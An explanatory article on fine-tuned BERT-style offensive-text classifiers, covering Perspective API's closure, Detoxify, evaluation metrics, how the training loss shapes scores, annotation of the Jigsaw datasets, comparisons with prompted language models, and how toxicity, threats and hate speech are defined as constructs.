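# Fine-tuned transformer classifiers for offensive text: annotators, thresholds and the validity of scores

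## What offensive-text classifiers are and where their scores are used

An offensive-text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be toxic, threatening, insulting or otherwise abusive. Developers commonly build one by taking a language model already trained on unlabelled text, such as BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, and training it further on comments that people have labelled. Websites use the scores to moderate discussions, and social scientists use them to count abuse across millions of posts. AI companies use them to clean their language models' training text and to test the models' output.

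Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, paid Americans on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-step scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each comment. All five rated "holy shit, you are perfect!" as "not at all toxic". Perspective API, a free classifier that the Google unit Jigsaw has run since 2017, scored the same comment 0.83, which is above the 0.75 threshold that Kumar and colleagues used to classify comments as toxic.

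The people who rated the comment are its annotators, and each of their answers is a label. Five labels are awkward to train or test a program on, so researchers usually combine them. They can take a majority vote, which gives a single "gold label", or keep the share of annotators who chose a category, which gives a "soft label". *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) compares three public datasets that differ on this point. Where four of five annotators call a text offensive, Jigsaw's dataset records 0.8, while HateXplain and the Social Bias Inference Corpus record only that the text is offensive.

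The score is the classifier's output, and the classifier can produce one for any text, including texts no annotator has seen. The score looks much like a soft label, but this resemblance doesn't establish that 0.83 means "83% of people would object."

The threshold is the score at or above which a text is flagged. The user chooses it, and it is not part of the model. Arhin and colleagues set theirs for Perspective at 0.5, so a comment with a toxicity score of 0.6 counts as offensive in their study but benign in Kumar and colleagues' study. Some texts score below both thresholds. Perspective gave 0.48 to an all-caps message calling Republican politicians clowns. Raters gave the same message an average of 0.75, after the researchers converted the five-step ratings to a 0-to-1 scale.

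### Moderation, social research and language models

Perspective is a web service. A site sends it text and receives numerical scores, which the site's own software then acts on. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, describe the usual arrangements: the software may warn a writer before the comment is published, sort the moderators' queue by score, or publish everything below a threshold without human review. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* also describes filters for readers. A plugin for the forum software Discourse let administrators set thresholds for warning writers and for flagging posts to moderators, and could also score existing posts. Jigsaw lists the New York Times among the users of a tool that shows the scores to human reviewers.

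A wrong score does more harm in some of these arrangements than in others. A writer can ignore a mistaken warning, but when software publishes comments automatically, nobody reviews a threat that it wrongly lets through. Kumar and colleagues found that Perspective tended to flag too much, and concluded that it was better suited to ranking comments and informing moderators than to removing comments outright.

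Social researchers use these classifiers because they can score far more text than people could label. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) studied who makes personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages, which held 63 million comments. They had crowd workers label about 116,000 comments, with at least ten workers for each, then trained a classifier on those labels and used it to score the rest. By their test, the classifier was as good as the pooled judgement of three workers. Using the full set of scores, they showed that most attacks did not come from a small group of malicious users, and that anonymous posting was not the main source either. Such questions would have been hard to answer with a labelled sample of ordinary size.

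Other researchers use an existing classifier. Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, scored tweets with Perspective, but first had three workers label each tweet in a sample and tuned the threshold against the majority vote. That check matters because the classifier's errors carry over into the study's findings. If the classifier misses one group's insults more often than another's, the first group looks more polite than it is.

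Language-model developers later began using Perspective too. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew in *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. To filter training data, developers score a large body of text and remove whatever scores above the threshold before training starts. To evaluate a model, they score the text it writes. Filtering is harder to check afterwards because harmless text that the filter removes never reaches the model, and people rarely read it.

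### Perspective, Detoxify and the closure at the end of 2026

Jigsaw started in 2010 as Google Ideas and was renamed in 2016. Rieder and Skop trace Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw's staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Much of the method came from the Wikipedia study, and the New York Times contributed 16 million moderated comments. After its launch in 2017, Perspective expanded to 18 languages and added separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and severe toxicity. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

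Jigsaw also published labelled comments and ran three public competitions on them between 2018 and 2020. Laura Hanu, at the moderation company Unitary, built Detoxify, a set of three open models, one for each competition. Anyone can download the models and run them on their own machine. In *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the documentation for one of the three, Unitary recommends them for research, for further training on carefully constructed data, and for helping moderators find harmful content faster.

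Jigsaw will end its Perspective service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and is offering users no direct help in moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and fewer people now need a separate tool like Perspective.

The loss to researchers is considerable, and Hartmann and colleagues have tried to measure it. They searched three databases of academic papers and narrowed 768 records to 241 papers that use or study Perspective.

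| What researchers did with Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Tested it, or compared another classifier with it | 83 |
| Evaluated language models with it | 61 |
| Measured toxicity in social research | 50 |
| Filtered training text | 29 |
| Criticised it as a tool | 18 |

The middle three rows add up to 140 papers, or 58%, in which Perspective was the measuring instrument and its errors could affect the results unnoticed. The individual counts are slightly uncertain. One author sorted the papers by hand, and a language model that repeated the sorting as a check agreed on the type of use only 80% of the time, though the author changed just three labels after looking again. The search also missed at least 12 papers that turned up later through citations, and the total includes them.

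Many people settled on Perspective because it was free and fast, returned a single number, and had Google's backing. Hartmann and colleagues argue that its use then became habitual, because once benchmarks such as RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, two standard tests for language models, had built it in, new studies needed it to be comparable with old ones. They do not think the validity of its scores explains its popularity, but they report that it did better than academic hate-speech models on real-world data, where all of them did badly.

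Its users now have roughly three kinds of replacement. Open classifiers such as Detoxify are the closest substitute, and a researcher can keep the exact model and rerun it years later. However, Detoxify covers only seven languages, and because it was trained on Jigsaw's data, its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Researchers should also record which version they use, because Unitary warns that the copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face currently give different results from those in its own library.

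Companies also offer moderation endpoints, web services that work much as Perspective did. OpenAI's is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. Its default model name always points to the latest model, so scores can shift even if the user changes nothing. The newest option is a prompted language model, such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, which checks the text against a written policy supplied with it. This is more flexible, but whoever writes the policy defines what the model measures, so readers of a study need to see the prompt to know what its scores mean.

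Hartmann and colleagues find no available classifier that has both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures. They recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible. Between May and August 2026, they also collected Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets and saved them for comparison in later work. Nobody will be able to score new texts with Perspective after it shuts down.

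### Counting right and wrong flags

The standard measures of a classifier's performance all come from one small table. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic according to their gold labels. A model flags 120 comments, and 80 of those are toxic.

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 860 (true negatives) | 880 |
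| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A true positive is a toxic comment that the model flags. A false positive is a harmless comment that the model flags, such as a compliment with a swear word in it.

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 80/120 = 0.67, so one flag in three is a mistake. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of toxic comments that the model flags, here 80/100 = 0.80, so the model misses a fifth of them. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the model flags, here 40/900, or about 0.04.

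F1 combines precision and recall into one number by taking their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of the two is low:

F1 = 2 × (0.67 × 0.80) / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

Accuracy is the share of all comments that the model gets right, (80 + 860)/1,000 = 0.94. It looks much better than the other figures, mostly because harmless comments are so common. A program that never flagged anything would reach 0.90 on the same data. In the random sample of Wikipedia comments that Wulczyn and colleagues had labelled, only 0.9% were attacks, so the same program would be 99.1% accurate there.

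Precision and recall can come apart badly in practice. Kumar and colleagues posted 200 comments to an Instagram account to see which would set off the site's warning about hurtful language. They had picked 150 that raters found very toxic and 50 that raters found close to harmless. The warning appeared for 41 of the toxic comments and for none of the others, which makes a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.27. A user who only ever saw the warnings would think the system excellent. (The perfect precision is also less impressive than it looks, since the harmless comments were few and fairly clear-cut.)

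All of these figures were calculated at one threshold. Lowering it would catch more toxic comments but also flag more harmless ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The 1,000 comments contain 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the toxic comment scores higher in 85,500 of them and there are no ties, the AUC is 0.95. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average.

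AUCs in this field tend to be high. The best of the Wikipedia models reached 0.966, and Unitary reports an average of 0.986 across categories for the first Detoxify model, compared with 0.989 for the competition's top entry. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave a model's AUC unchanged, but a site with its threshold at 0.75 would stop flagging anything because no score could exceed 0.5.

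### Reliability and validity

None of these measures can be better than the gold labels that determine what counts as "toxic" in the table. Two older ideas from measurement theory help in judging both the labels and the scores.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same text gives the same result. To measure it for annotators, researchers ask the same people again or ask different people. A classifier is almost automatically reliable if its weights and software stay fixed, but Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, in which about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

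Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of a stated construct for a stated use. A construct is the explicitly defined property that the score is meant to measure, such as toxicity or threat. A score can therefore be valid enough for sorting a moderator's queue but still be a poor measure of hate speech in a parliament.

A classifier's scores can be highly reliable without being valid. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* gives the example of a student's complaint, "I am tired of writing this stupid essay", which Detoxify scores at 99.70% toxic. Without the word "stupid", the score is 0.05%. The same copy of the model should return the same two scores every time, and both would be reasonable for a detector of rude words. But the first is hard to defend as a measure of whether the sentence would drive anyone out of a discussion.

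## How a BERT-style model is fine-tuned to produce a score

A BERT-style classifier consists of a large encoder that turns a text into a list of numbers and a small layer on top that turns those numbers into scores. The small layer is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows what a score of 0.77 estimates.

### From a comment to six scores

Before fine-tuning, the encoder's developers pre-train it on text by hiding some of the words and adjusting the network until it predicts them well from the words on either side. The text needs no labels because the hidden words are the correct answers. Detoxify also uses two successors to BERT. According to Unitary, Facebook's RoBERTa (2019) drops one of BERT's training tasks and trains about ten times longer on larger batches of text, and XLM-RoBERTa extends RoBERTa to 100 languages using 2.5 terabytes of web text.

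Pre-training teaches the network how people use words, including insults, but not which comments count as toxic. Some researchers pre-train the encoder further on abusive language before training it on labeled comments. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) mentions extra pre-training on a million posts from banned Reddit communities.

The public code notebook *Multi-label DistilBert model trained (/fine-tuned) on toxicity dataset* fine-tunes DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. A tokenizer first splits each comment into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. It also lowercases everything, so capitals used for shouting are lost before the text reaches the model. It puts a special marker at the start and cuts the comment off at 512 tokens.

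The encoder then computes a vector of 768 numbers for each token, and each vector depends on all the other tokens in the comment. The classifier uses only the vector at the opening marker, which serves as a summary of the whole text. Call this vector h. For each category, a linear layer multiplies h by a set of weights w and adds a constant b, which gives a number called the logit:

z = w · h + b

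The logit can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of 1.2 gives 0.77. *xList-Hate* (2026) uses a single linear layer of this kind, while the notebook has another small layer between the encoder and the linear layer. In both cases, training adjusts the encoder's weights as well as those of the added layers.

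Each category has its own weights and its own sigmoid, so a comment that insults and threatens someone can score 0.9 in both categories. The usual alternative, the softmax function, makes the scores add up to 1. That suits categories that exclude each other, but here a higher threat score would push the insult score down.

### What the loss makes the score estimate

Training needs a measure of how wrong a score is. For a score p and a label y, the standard choice is binary cross-entropy:

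loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the label is 1, only the first term counts, and the loss is small when p is close to 1. If the label is 0, only the second term counts. A soft label such as 0.6 gives weight to both, so at a logit of 1.2 the loss is 0.6 × 0.26 + 0.4 × 1.46 = 0.74.

| Label | Loss at a score of 0.77 | Score minus label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | −0.23 |
| 0 | 1.46 | +0.77 |
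| 0.6 | 0.74 | +0.17 |

The last column gives the slope of the loss with respect to the logit, which sets the size and direction of the correction. Training lowers the logit when the slope is positive. For this score, the downward correction from a label of 0 is more than three times as large as the upward correction from a label of 1.

The notebook averages this loss over six categories and 16 comments, adjusts all the weights slightly, then moves on to the next 16 comments. Its first recorded loss is 0.70, close to the 0.69 (ln 2) that a model gets by scoring everything 0.5. One pass through the 159,571 comments takes 9,974 steps, or about 70 minutes on one graphics processor, and the notebook makes three passes. It sets aside no comments for validation, so its falling loss doesn't measure how well the model would do on new text.

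Now suppose that a text's label would vary if the labelling were repeated with other annotators, and that it would average q. The loss is linear in y, so the average loss is

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

and its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The average loss is therefore smallest when p = q, which means that the best possible score is the expected label. At q = 0.6 a score of 0.77 costs 0.74 and a score of 0.60 costs 0.67. No score can do better than 0.67 on that text, so a loss well above zero may reflect disagreement between annotators and not a bad model.

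The expected label depends on how the developers combined the annotators' answers. With soft labels, it is the expected share of annotators who choose the category. If the developers used majority votes, it is the probability that a majority chooses the category, which is usually closer to 0 or 1. The table is based on the assumption that annotators answer independently and that all are equally likely to call a given text toxic.

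| Chance that one annotator says "toxic" | Soft label | At least 3 of 5 annotators | At least 2 of 4 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

In the right-hand column, a two-two tie counts as toxic, so a text that most annotators would call harmless (the 0.4 row) gets a target above 0.5. Two developers could have the same annotators label the same comments and end up with models whose scores mean different things, just because they treated ties differently.

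A real model only approaches this best possible score. Most comments appear in the data once, with one label, so the model has to average over comments that the encoder represents in similar ways. Repeated passes through the same data can also push its scores too close to 0 and 1. A finished model therefore has to be tested for calibration, which is how well its scores match observed frequencies. The value of q is always an average over the particular people who labelled the data.

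### The Jigsaw comments and their questions

Most public toxicity classifiers were trained on one or both of two Jigsaw datasets. The older one consists of comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. According to *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018), crowd workers judged 9.6% of these comments toxic by majority vote. This is higher than the rate on Wikipedia. Abuse was so rare there that the researchers who built the dataset added extra comments from banned users. In the companion data on personal attacks, 11.7% of comments were attacks, about 13 times the rate in a random sample.

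It is hard to find out what the workers were asked. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) gives five possible answers, from "very toxic" through "neither" to "very healthy". The current documentation of Unitary's *Detoxify* gives a single question with four answers for all of Jigsaw's competitions, and *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) notes that the competition data doesn't include a description of the annotation procedure. The rules for combining answers vary too. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* counts a comment as toxic if at least three workers call it toxic and they outnumber those who call it healthy. A comment with three votes for toxic, two for healthy and five for "neither" would be toxic by that rule, but harmless by the rule that requires more than half the votes.

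Civil Comments is better documented. According to the description included with the copy in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, the comments come from a plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. The company behind the plugin released the comments when it shut down, and Jigsaw paid for labels. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) lists the four answers annotators could give: "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". The instructions define a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion. Annotators saw each comment without the one it replied to.

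The dataset stores a soft label that counts both "toxic" and "very toxic" ratings, though developers often convert it to a yes-or-no label. For evaluation, *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) follows the competition and counts a comment as toxic if the share is 0.5 or higher. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that two-thirds of the comments in reply threads have exactly four annotators, so the four-annotator column in the table above describes the typical case, including ties.

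Annotators also marked types of toxicity, such as threats. The counts below come from *Hate, Obscenity, and Insults* (2021) for Wikipedia and from *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024) for the Civil Comments validation set. The Civil Comments counts cover only comments already marked as toxic.

| Label | Wikipedia, 159,571 training comments | Civil Comments, 97,320 validation comments |
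|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 15,294 (9.6%) | 7,671 (7.9%) |
| Insult | 7,877 (4.9%) | 5,769 (5.9%) |
| Obscene | 8,449 (5.3%) | 525 (0.5%) |
| Identity attack | 1,405 (0.9%) | 664 (0.7%) |
| Threat | 478 (0.3%) | 224 (0.2%) |

Threats are rare in both datasets, but obscenity is ten times less common in the news comments than in the other dataset. Models trained on the two therefore learn the label "toxic" from quite different mixtures of abuse.

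### Learning a label that almost never occurs

With 478 threats in 159,571 comments, a model that gives every comment a threat score of 0.003 has an average loss of only 0.02 on that category, even though it has learned only the base rate. Training reaches roughly this point quickly. At the start, when every score is near 0.5, the comments without threats outnumber the threats by 333 to 1 and lower all the scores. Once the scores reach 0.003, each comment without a threat has a very small effect on them and each threat a very large one, so the opposing effects cancel out. Any further learning about threats depends on how those 478 comments differ from the rest, and in batches of 16 a threat appears about once in 21 steps.

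A common remedy is a class weight, which multiplies the loss on every positive example by some number W. The derivation above then gives a different best score:

p = Wq / (Wq + 1 − q)

The weight W multiplies the odds, the chance of a threat divided by the chance of no threat. With W = 100, a comment with a 1% chance of being a threat gets a score of 0.50, and one with a 10% chance gets 0.92, so the scores greatly overstate the probability of a threat. If the developer has reported the weight, a user can undo the shift by subtracting ln W from the logit. In theory, the shift does not change the order of the comments.

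Resampling has the same effect on the scores. A developer who keeps every threat but only one in a hundred of the other comments also multiplies the odds by 100, but has only about 2,000 comments left to train on. Repeating each threat 100 times avoids discarding data, but the model then trains repeatedly on the same 478 texts and may memorise them. Neither method adds the more varied examples of threats that the model needs.

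Resampling can also have effects that the developer didn't intend. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) reports that 14.9% of the Civil Comments that mention an identity group are toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. It therefore recommends controlling for identity mentions within each class when balancing toxic and harmless comments, because otherwise the model may rely on the identity words.

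Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested a more elaborate weighting on 160,000 Civil Comments, giving more weight to rare combinations of identity group and label. For all eight identity groups, harmless comments about the group ranked below toxic comments more often than before. But the average gap between scores and observed frequencies rose from 0.013 to 0.042, and overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926. Among harmless comments that mentioned white people, the average score fell from 0.21 to 0.13, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. These percentages are imprecise because that test group had only 276 comments, including toxic ones. Still, the scores did not shift by a constant amount that a user could subtract afterwards, and rescaling all the logits by a single factor didn't help.

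### Detoxify and its reported figures

Detoxify's three models follow this recipe with different encoders and different data. Unitary reports one headline figure for each, alongside the best competition entry.

| Model | Encoder | Training data | What the figure measures | Detoxify | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | BERT | Wikipedia | Mean AUC over six categories | 0.986 | 0.989 |
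| unbiased | RoBERTa | Civil Comments and Wikipedia | Overall AUC combined with AUCs for identity groups | 0.937 | 0.947 |
| multilingual | XLM-RoBERTa | Both, with translations | AUC for toxicity in six languages other than English | 0.921 | 0.954 |

The small gaps are a good result for Detoxify, because the best entries combined several models and each Detoxify model is a single network. The rows can't be compared with each other, because each competition used its own measure and test set. In particular, 0.937 doesn't mean that the "unbiased" model is worse than the original, because part of that figure comes from harder comparisons, such as whether harmless comments that mention gay people score lower than toxic comments that don't. To do well on these comparisons, Unitary trained the model to predict both a comment's toxicity and the identities it mentions, and gave extra weight to the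 toxicity labels of comments with identity labels.

Averages also hide variation. The multilingual model's AUC ranges from 0.892 in Italian to 0.972 in Turkish. For the original model, Unitary gives only the mean over six categories, which weights threats and general toxicity equally although there are far fewer examples of threats. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* reports 689 threats in the full competition data, which leaves 211 for the test set, listed by TensorFlow as 63,978 comments.

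Even if a classifier had a very high AUC for threats, most of the comments it flagged could be false alarms. Suppose that at some threshold it catches 90% of the test threats and wrongly flags 2% of the other comments. It would then flag 190 threats and about 1,275 comments that are not threats, so its precision would be 13%.

The 0.986 was also measured on comments from the same source as the training data. Yue ran the original model on 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments, which it had not trained on. At a threshold of 0.6, it found 35% of the comments that the crowd called toxic. At a threshold low enough to flag as many comments as the crowd did, it found 54%, and 46% of its flags were wrong. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.58 for the original model and 0.59 for the unbiased one on human-written posts labelled for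 hate speech. Some of those errors occur because many toxic comments are not hate speech, but researchers who use Detoxify to look for hate speech get those errors too.

### Fine-tuned encoders against prompted language models

A prompted language model needs no training labels, only a written question and definition. Yue's comparison on Civil Comments is the largest recent test of whether such a model's answers match those of human annotators. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect. Every program in the table flags about 7.6% of comments, the same share as the crowd did. The language models labelled a sample of 60,668 comments, and the encoders labelled all 1.25 million.

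| Labeller | Kappa | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify unbiased (trained on these labels) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| CardiffNLP offensive-language encoder | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Detoxify original | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| One human annotator | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, prompted | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompted | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
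| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Dynabench hate-speech encoder | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The top row is not a fair test, because that model was trained on these labels. The original Detoxify model wasn't, and it still agreed with the crowd much better than any of the seven language models Yue tried. It even did better than a single annotator measured against the majority of the others. It had the advantage of being trained on labels from Jigsaw's other crowd of annotators, who were judging much the same thing. That advantage seems to matter a lot, because the encoder in the bottom row, which was fine-tuned for hate speech, did worse than every language model. So fine-tuning helps when the training labels match the question, but guarantees little on its own.

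When the Claude models used their own judgement of what is toxic, Haiku flagged 22% of comments and Sonnet 27%, far more than the crowd did. Many of the extra flags were on comments that address someone directly. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. Detoxify, set to flag as many comments as the crowd did, flagged 3% and 8% of these two groups. The language models answered without reasoning first in these runs, and Yue included no Claude model larger than Sonnet, so a stronger setup might come closer to the crowd.

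Other comparisons are closer. Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label 7,838 texts that language models had written and people had labelled for hate speech. It reached an F1 of 0.865, while the best fine-tuned encoder, TweetHate, reached 0.844 in their run and 0.864 in the study they were repeating. The two are nearly tied, but the encoders had some advantage because Becker and colleagues chose each one's threshold to maximise its F1 on the same texts. *From Specialization to Generalization* still finds BERT-style encoders ahead on most hate-speech benchmarks, and *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports a slight lead for them on toxicity.

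*ToxiFrench* (2025), by contrast, found that fine-tuning CamemBERT, a small French relative of BERT, improved it a lot but still left it behind the best language models. The differences between models came entirely from the less clear-cut comments, which people had labelled by hand. CamemBERT remained competitive on unambiguous toxicity.

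## What toxicity, threats and harassment mean as things to measure

Labels can match a researcher's question only if the question has a definite meaning, and "Is this comment toxic?" doesn't have one until someone defines "toxic". Political scientists have long had the same problem with words like "democracy", and their way of handling it also works for classifiers.

### From a contested concept to a score

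Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, separate four levels. The first is the background concept, which is everything people mean by a word. The second is the construct (they call it the "systematized concept"), which is the one meaning a researcher picks and defines. The third is the procedures for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores. For a toxicity classifier, the procedures include the question annotators answer, the rule for combining their answers and the trained model.

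On this account, someone who thinks toxicity should include condescension wants a different construct from that of a classifier that leaves it out. They haven't found an error in the classifier, and testing it won't settle the disagreement. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) similarly argue that disputes over how to define fairness are about values, although researchers have mostly conducted them in mathematics.

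Adcock and Collier also think a one-sentence definition is not enough. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) show what a fuller definition involves, with text that demeans social groups as their example. They first choose the groups, such as women and people over 40. Then they list the linguistic patterns that count, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Last, they decide who will look for the patterns, what guidelines those people need and how to add up the counts. A colleague who knows nothing about machine learning could read the list of patterns and object that it omits slurs. That omission would be much harder to notice in a trained model's weights.

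Skipping these steps can do damage. Jacobs and Wallach describe American healthcare models that pick patients for extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but needs are hard to observe, so the models predicted costs. Black patients had cost much less than white patients with comparable needs, and in one model only 18% of the selected patients were Black, a problem that more accurate cost predictions would not have fixed.

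A toxicity classifier can have a high AUC without measuring toxicity, because AUC only shows how well the model predicts its labels. Agreement between two classifiers may not add much evidence either. Hartmann and colleagues point out that toxicity benchmarks usually reuse the annotation scheme behind Perspective's training data, so a good result on them mostly shows that Perspective learned the scheme.

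### Six constructs that overlap

The table briefly defines each construct and gives invented examples. It uses Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity and follows Hartmann and colleagues in defining hate speech. The definition of incivility comes from *Incivility Does Not Exist* (Vargiu, Nai and Garzia), and the definition of threat comes from *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026). For offensive language and harassment, the table uses ordinary working definitions.

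| Construct | Definition | Falls under it | Falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Vulgar or insulting wording | "This fucking bus is late again" | "Nobody here wants to hear from you. Log off" |
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave a discussion | "Nobody here wants to hear from you. Log off" | "This fucking bus is late again" |
| Incivility | A breach of politeness norms that is also socially inappropriate | A candidate calls an opponent a clown in a televised debate | A friend calls another friend a clown over dinner |
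| Hate speech | An attack on people for a protected characteristic | "Immigrants are vermin" | "Landlords are vermin" |
| Threat | An expressed intention to put a person or group in a bad situation | "I'll be waiting by your car tonight" | "I hope somebody steals your car" |
| Harassment | Unwanted conduct towards a person that persists or that several people join in | Daily messages after a request to stop | A single insult from a stranger |

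Hate speech doesn't have to be rude. Schouten and colleagues count a claim that praises one's own group as hate speech if an expert would reject it, such as the claim that white people invented civilisation. A classifier built to find rudeness is unlikely to flag that sentence.

Kumar and colleagues found that annotators who unanimously called a comment toxic could still disagree about whether it was a threat or an insult. A separate threat score therefore depends on a distinction that annotators may not draw consistently.

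The wording of the question also affects what the labels measure. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) includes a template in which raters decide whether a comment encourages violence or harm, including self-harm. A model could learn to predict their answers perfectly and still be a poor threat detector, because a threat such as "I'll burn your house down" doesn't encourage anyone else to act. "Somebody should burn his house down" does encourage violence, but the writer isn't threatening to commit it.

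### Threats and the people who send and receive them

"I will kill you" is a joke when said to a friend who has just given away the end of a film, but the same words from a former partner may be a reason to call the police. The two cases differ in what the sender means and how the recipient could reasonably take it, and those don't always match. Someone who only wants to frighten a person has no plan to act, but most people would still call the message a threat. A stranger may also be terrified by a joke. A moderator who wants to protect recipients might count that joke as a threat, while a researcher counting aggressive users probably wouldn't, so a codebook (the written rules for annotators) has to specify whether the sender's or the recipient's perspective applies.

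A text classifier has no access to the sender's mind or the recipient's situation, so at best its score is an average over everyone who writes similar words. If nine in ten comments like "I will kill you" in the training data were jokes, and the annotators recognised all of them, the best score for such a comment would be 0.1. That score would be correct on average but badly misleading for the one comment in ten that was a real threat.

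Schouten and colleagues offer a useful way to take such sentences apart. Their scheme separates what a comment describes from the author's attitude towards it, which can be belief, desire or intent. Applied to three sentences about the same future event, it gives different answers:

| Comment | Author's attitude | Threat? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to get you fired" | Intends it | Yes |
| "I hope you get fired" | Wants it | No |
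| "You'll get fired if you post that" | Believes it | No, if it is only a warning |

Schouten and colleagues count losing a job as a threatened harm because they follow an earlier dataset, the Implicit Hate Corpus, whose definition deliberately goes beyond threats to "life or limb". Perspective's threat attribute covers only pain, injury or violence. A researcher who switched from Perspective's definition to the broader one could find more threats even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

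The last row also shows why conditional threats are hard to classify. "If you touch that wire, it'll kill you" is a warning, because the harm doesn't come from the speaker. "If you come to the meeting, you'll regret it" has almost the same grammar but is probably a threat, and the condition makes it useful for controlling somebody. "You'll get fired if you post that" is a statement of belief, unless the person who writes it is the one who would report the post, in which case it is a veiled statement of intent.

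People as well as models have trouble recognizing veiled threats. *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing* (Nario, Lees and colleagues, 2021) puts threats hidden behind inoffensive language in a category called "masked harm". In an early version of the rating task, raters missed the openly toxic test comment "Peter is an idiot" 43% of the time. Asking them two questions beforehand to make them think about the task cut this to 5%, but they still often missed veiled threats. Adding a table of types with examples further improved their accuracy.

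A BERT model trained on the resulting labels detected covert toxicity only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.52 for a model trained only on ordinary toxicity labels. The test covered every kind of covert toxicity, and the raters had mostly marked jokes and disguised words, so the result is weak evidence about threats in particular. It does suggest that better instructions alone aren't enough for a model to detect covert toxicity well.

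### Slurs, quotation and counterspeech

Reported and reclaimed slurs are easy to define but hard to detect. A person who writes "He called me a …" and then spells out the slur is reporting hate speech. The wording is offensive, but the writer isn't attacking anyone. A reclaimed slur is one that members of a group use among themselves. Whether a slur is being used this way depends on who is speaking to whom, which often can't be told from the text.

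Counterspeech, which challenges hateful speech, is hard to classify because it can also be toxic. "Stop calling refugees vermin" repeats a hateful comparison in order to reject it and shouldn't count as hate speech. "You disgusting bigot, stop calling refugees vermin" isn't hate speech either, but it is rude and might well drive the other person out of the conversation. Flagging this second comment is an error for a hate-speech detector but arguably correct for a toxicity detector.

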